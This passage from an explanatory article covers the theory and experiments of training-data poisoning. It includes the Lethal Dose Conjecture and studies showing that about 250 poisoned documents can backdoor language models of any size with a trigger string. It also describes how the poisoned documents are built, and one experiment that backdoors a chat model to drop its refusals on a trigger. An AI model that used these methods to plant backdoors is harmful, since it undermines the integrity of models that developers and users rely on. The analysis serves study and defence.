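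The theorem proves that suitable replacements exist, but it doesn't give an attacker a practical way to find them. It also applies only if the failure has a reasonable chance of happening without an attack. For example, the chance of getting 6,000 heads in 10,000 coin tosses is negligible, and an attacker who wanted that result would typically have to turn over 1,000 coins. For a target of 60% heads, the attacker would have to turn over about 10% of the coins however many there were. A learner that almost never fails on an input can therefore tolerate a fixed share of poisoned examples.

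Knowing the data in advance makes a large difference. Mahloujifar and colleagues contrast their result with earlier attacks in which the attacker controls a share p of the examples and must choose each one without seeing later ones. Those attacks also keep the labels correct, but are only known to raise the error by an amount proportional to p.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proposes a limit that depends on how hard the task is to learn. For a given test input, let n₀ be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner predicts it correctly with a chosen probability, such as 75%. The conjecture is that an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data can reduce any learner's prediction to a guess by inserting or deleting, on average, about

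n/n₀

examples, up to a constant factor. If a task takes 500 examples to learn, about 100 changes to a training set of 50,000 would defeat any defence. The reasoning is that with one poison for every n₀ examples, a sample large enough to learn from will usually contain some poison.

The paper proves the conjecture for a few simple tasks. In one, the learner can already tell k classes apart and only has to learn which label belongs to which class, so n₀ is proportional to k. With 100 classes and 50,000 examples, each class has about 500 examples, and the attacker only has to mix up the labels of the target's class and one other. In another task, every input has its own unrelated label, so the learner can only memorise. In a third, each class is a round cloud of data with an unknown centre. The proofs exclude learners that ignore their data, since poison can't affect them.

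The paper also gives a more general argument. Suppose two possible data distributions call for different predictions and are a total variation distance d apart. A learner needs at least about 1/d clean examples to tell them apart, and an attacker who changes an average share d of the examples can make one look exactly like the other. If d = 0.001, the learner needs at least about 1,000 clean examples, and the attacker can do this by changing an average of about 50 examples out of 50,000.

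This doesn't prove the conjecture, because the learner may need far more than 1/d examples. Suppose a training set has a million labels for one kind of picture, 51% "dog" and 49% "wolf". In a random sample of about 1,100 labels, the majority is "dog" three times out of four, so n₀ is about 1,100 and n/n₀ is about 900. But if the learner takes the majority of all million labels, "dog" leads by 20,000, and adding 900 "wolf" labels doesn't change the result. With noisy labels, the n/n₀ rule can greatly overstate what an attacker can achieve.

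Where the rule holds, it explains why partition voting is close to the best possible defence. With n₀ examples in each part, there are n/n₀ mostly accurate models, so the vote can withstand a number of poisons proportional to n/n₀. A defender can raise that number by finding a learner that needs less data. Changing only the random alterations applied to images during training doubled the certified robustness of partition voting on CIFAR-10 without reducing accuracy, and tripled it on traffic signs.

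Kearns and Li had found a similar rate for learners that run in reasonable time. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, their general method tolerates a malicious share of roughly ln(s)/s, where s is the number of examples the original learner needs to reach the desired accuracy on clean data. At that share, a random sample of s examples contains no poison about once in s tries.

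### The study of 250 documents

Under the n/n₀ rule, an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training set, 1/n₀. But the rule describes the best possible learner, and ordinary training may fail at a much smaller share. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this on language models.

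They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each training set had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in at random positions. With three random seeds per combination, this made 72 models.

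The backdoor was harmless and was meant to make the model write gibberish after a short trigger string. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers measured success by the increase in perplexity after the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and an increase of 50 meant visibly broken text. With 250 or 500 documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size, while 100 documents didn't work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

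In these results, the number of documents needed was between 100 and 250 at each model size, so it grew by a factor of at most 2.5 while the standard training set grew more than twentyfold. That rules out growth in proportion to the data or to its square root over this range, but not slower growth. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may have offset some of the dilution. The runs that kept the model size fixed and used half or twice the usual data suggest that dilution had little effect, though they cover only a fourfold range.

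Smaller experiments gave similar results. The researchers continued training a model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. When the researchers fine-tuned a chat model to drop its refusals after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference.

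The study didn't test models above 13 billion parameters, more complicated behaviour, or whether the backdoors survive the full training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They did not survive a limited test with supervised fine-tuning. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The study also didn't filter the training data, although a document that ends in random tokens should be easy to detect.

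### Later evidence

In *SilentCall* (2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues found across 161 fine-tuning runs that attack success again tracked the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data, although no run succeeded with fewer than 750. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a reliable backdoor required 23 poisoned examples in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and at most 15 in one with 7 billion.

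The number of poisoned documents an attack needs varies a great deal with the task. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a harder behaviour, an action by a software agent, that would survive later training on clean data. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never worked at any of three model sizes. With 2,500, it worked on at most 1.4% of test prompts, even when the model had 32 attempts at each. These were single training runs, so small differences between them mean little.

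Clean data can help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small classifier on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. The training set also included correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. When they added the patch to test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the model classified 9.8% of them as 7s. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training set raised that to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 more 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%.

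Their explanation is that in the poisoned examples the patch always appears on a digit from 0 to 4, so the model can't tell which of the two calls for the label 7. Clean digits without the patch settle the question. In a simple regression model of this effect, the strength of the backdoor is

1 / (1 + c/k + c/(a + q·m))

where k is the number of poisons, m is the number of clean examples, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c reflect the penalty on large parameters, with c much larger than a. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisons, the strength is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. More clean data can't raise it above k/(k + c), which depends on the number of poisons alone.

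Other experiments do show clean data diluting the poison. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers who poisoned less than about 5% of the human preference data used to train a chat model failed to plant a general-purpose backdoor. In their own experiments, adding clean data weakened the poison's effect once an average training batch contained less than one poisoned example.

The share also matters when the attacker wants to make a language model worse in general. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that perplexity on clean text rose roughly in proportion to a power of the poisoned share. The exponent varied with the model's size and the length of training. They prove that for a smooth loss with a well-defined minimum, the exponent would normally be 2, because a small share ε moves θ by an amount proportional to ε and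 the clean loss is flat at its minimum. Non-integer exponents therefore need another explanation, and they propose that rare but influential examples are responsible.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculated how strong a trigger has to be in a model with a single neuron. If the poisoned share becomes 10,000 times smaller, the trigger has to be 100 times stronger when the neuron's features are fixed, but only 10 times stronger when the neuron learns them. Feature learning therefore makes small shares more dangerous, but it doesn't explain why a constant number of poisoned examples would be enough as the dataset grows, because a trigger of fixed strength still needs a fixed share of the data. The calculation also assumes unlimited data, so it can include the poisoned share but not the count.

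### When the count matters and when the share does

The bound on how far poison can move a score, 2kR²/(λn), shrinks as the training set grows, which seems to conflict with a constant number of poisons. But it does so only if the regularisation strength λ stays the same. In the earlier example with ten poisons and R = 1, it would fall from 0.2 for 10,000 examples to 0.002 for a million. If we instead fix the support vector machine's constant C, then λ = 1/(Cn), and the bound becomes

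2kCR²

which doesn't contain n. With C = 0.01, ten poisons can move a score by up to 0.2 whether the training set has 10,000 examples or a million. More data usually allows a weaker penalty, so λ often does fall as n grows.

The bound for stochastic gradient descent on a convex loss doesn't contain n either. For a single pass over the data, it is 2kαG, where α is the step size and G is the largest gradient. Steps on clean data don't increase it.

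These are only upper limits. To see what poison actually does, consider a linear model with one feature that is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Suppose that k poisons need the trigger to add T to the score, and that r clean examples contain the trigger but need it to add nothing. With squared error and the other weights held fixed, the learner chooses the trigger's weight v to minimise

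½k(T − v)² + ½rv² + ½λnv²

Setting the slope to zero gives

v = T × k/(k + r + λn)

The poisons have to outweigh both the penalty and the clean examples that contradict them. Clean examples without the trigger enter the formula only through n. The table gives v as a percentage of T for 250 poisons.

| Training examples | λ = 0.01, trigger absent from clean data | λ = 100/n, trigger absent from clean data | λ = 100/n, trigger in 1% of clean data |
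|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 71 | 71 | 56 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 71 | 19 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.4 | 71 | 2.4 |

Only the number of poisoned examples matters in the middle column, while their share of the data matters in the other two. Clarke and colleagues' model approaches the middle column as clean data becomes unlimited, with c in place of λn. The newsletters in the malicious noise example are like a trigger that occurs in clean data, so the attacker has to match a number of clean examples that grows with n. The same is true of poison meant to make a language model worse at ordinary text, because nearly every clean document contradicts it.

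A rare string in a web-scale training set resembles the case in the middle column, since almost no clean document contains it. This may partly explain why 250 documents were enough at every size, but the calculation is for a linear model and is not an established account of language models. Language models have non-convex losses and their parameters serve many purposes, so clean text without the trigger can still weaken a backdoor, as it did in the language-switching experiment.

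If the calculation is roughly right, a defender gains little from more clean data unless it contains the trigger, which the defender doesn't know. Partition voting avoids this problem because, if each part stays the same size, the number of models grows with n, and so does the number of poisoned examples the vote can tolerate. For a language model, however, this would mean giving up the benefit of training one model on all the data.
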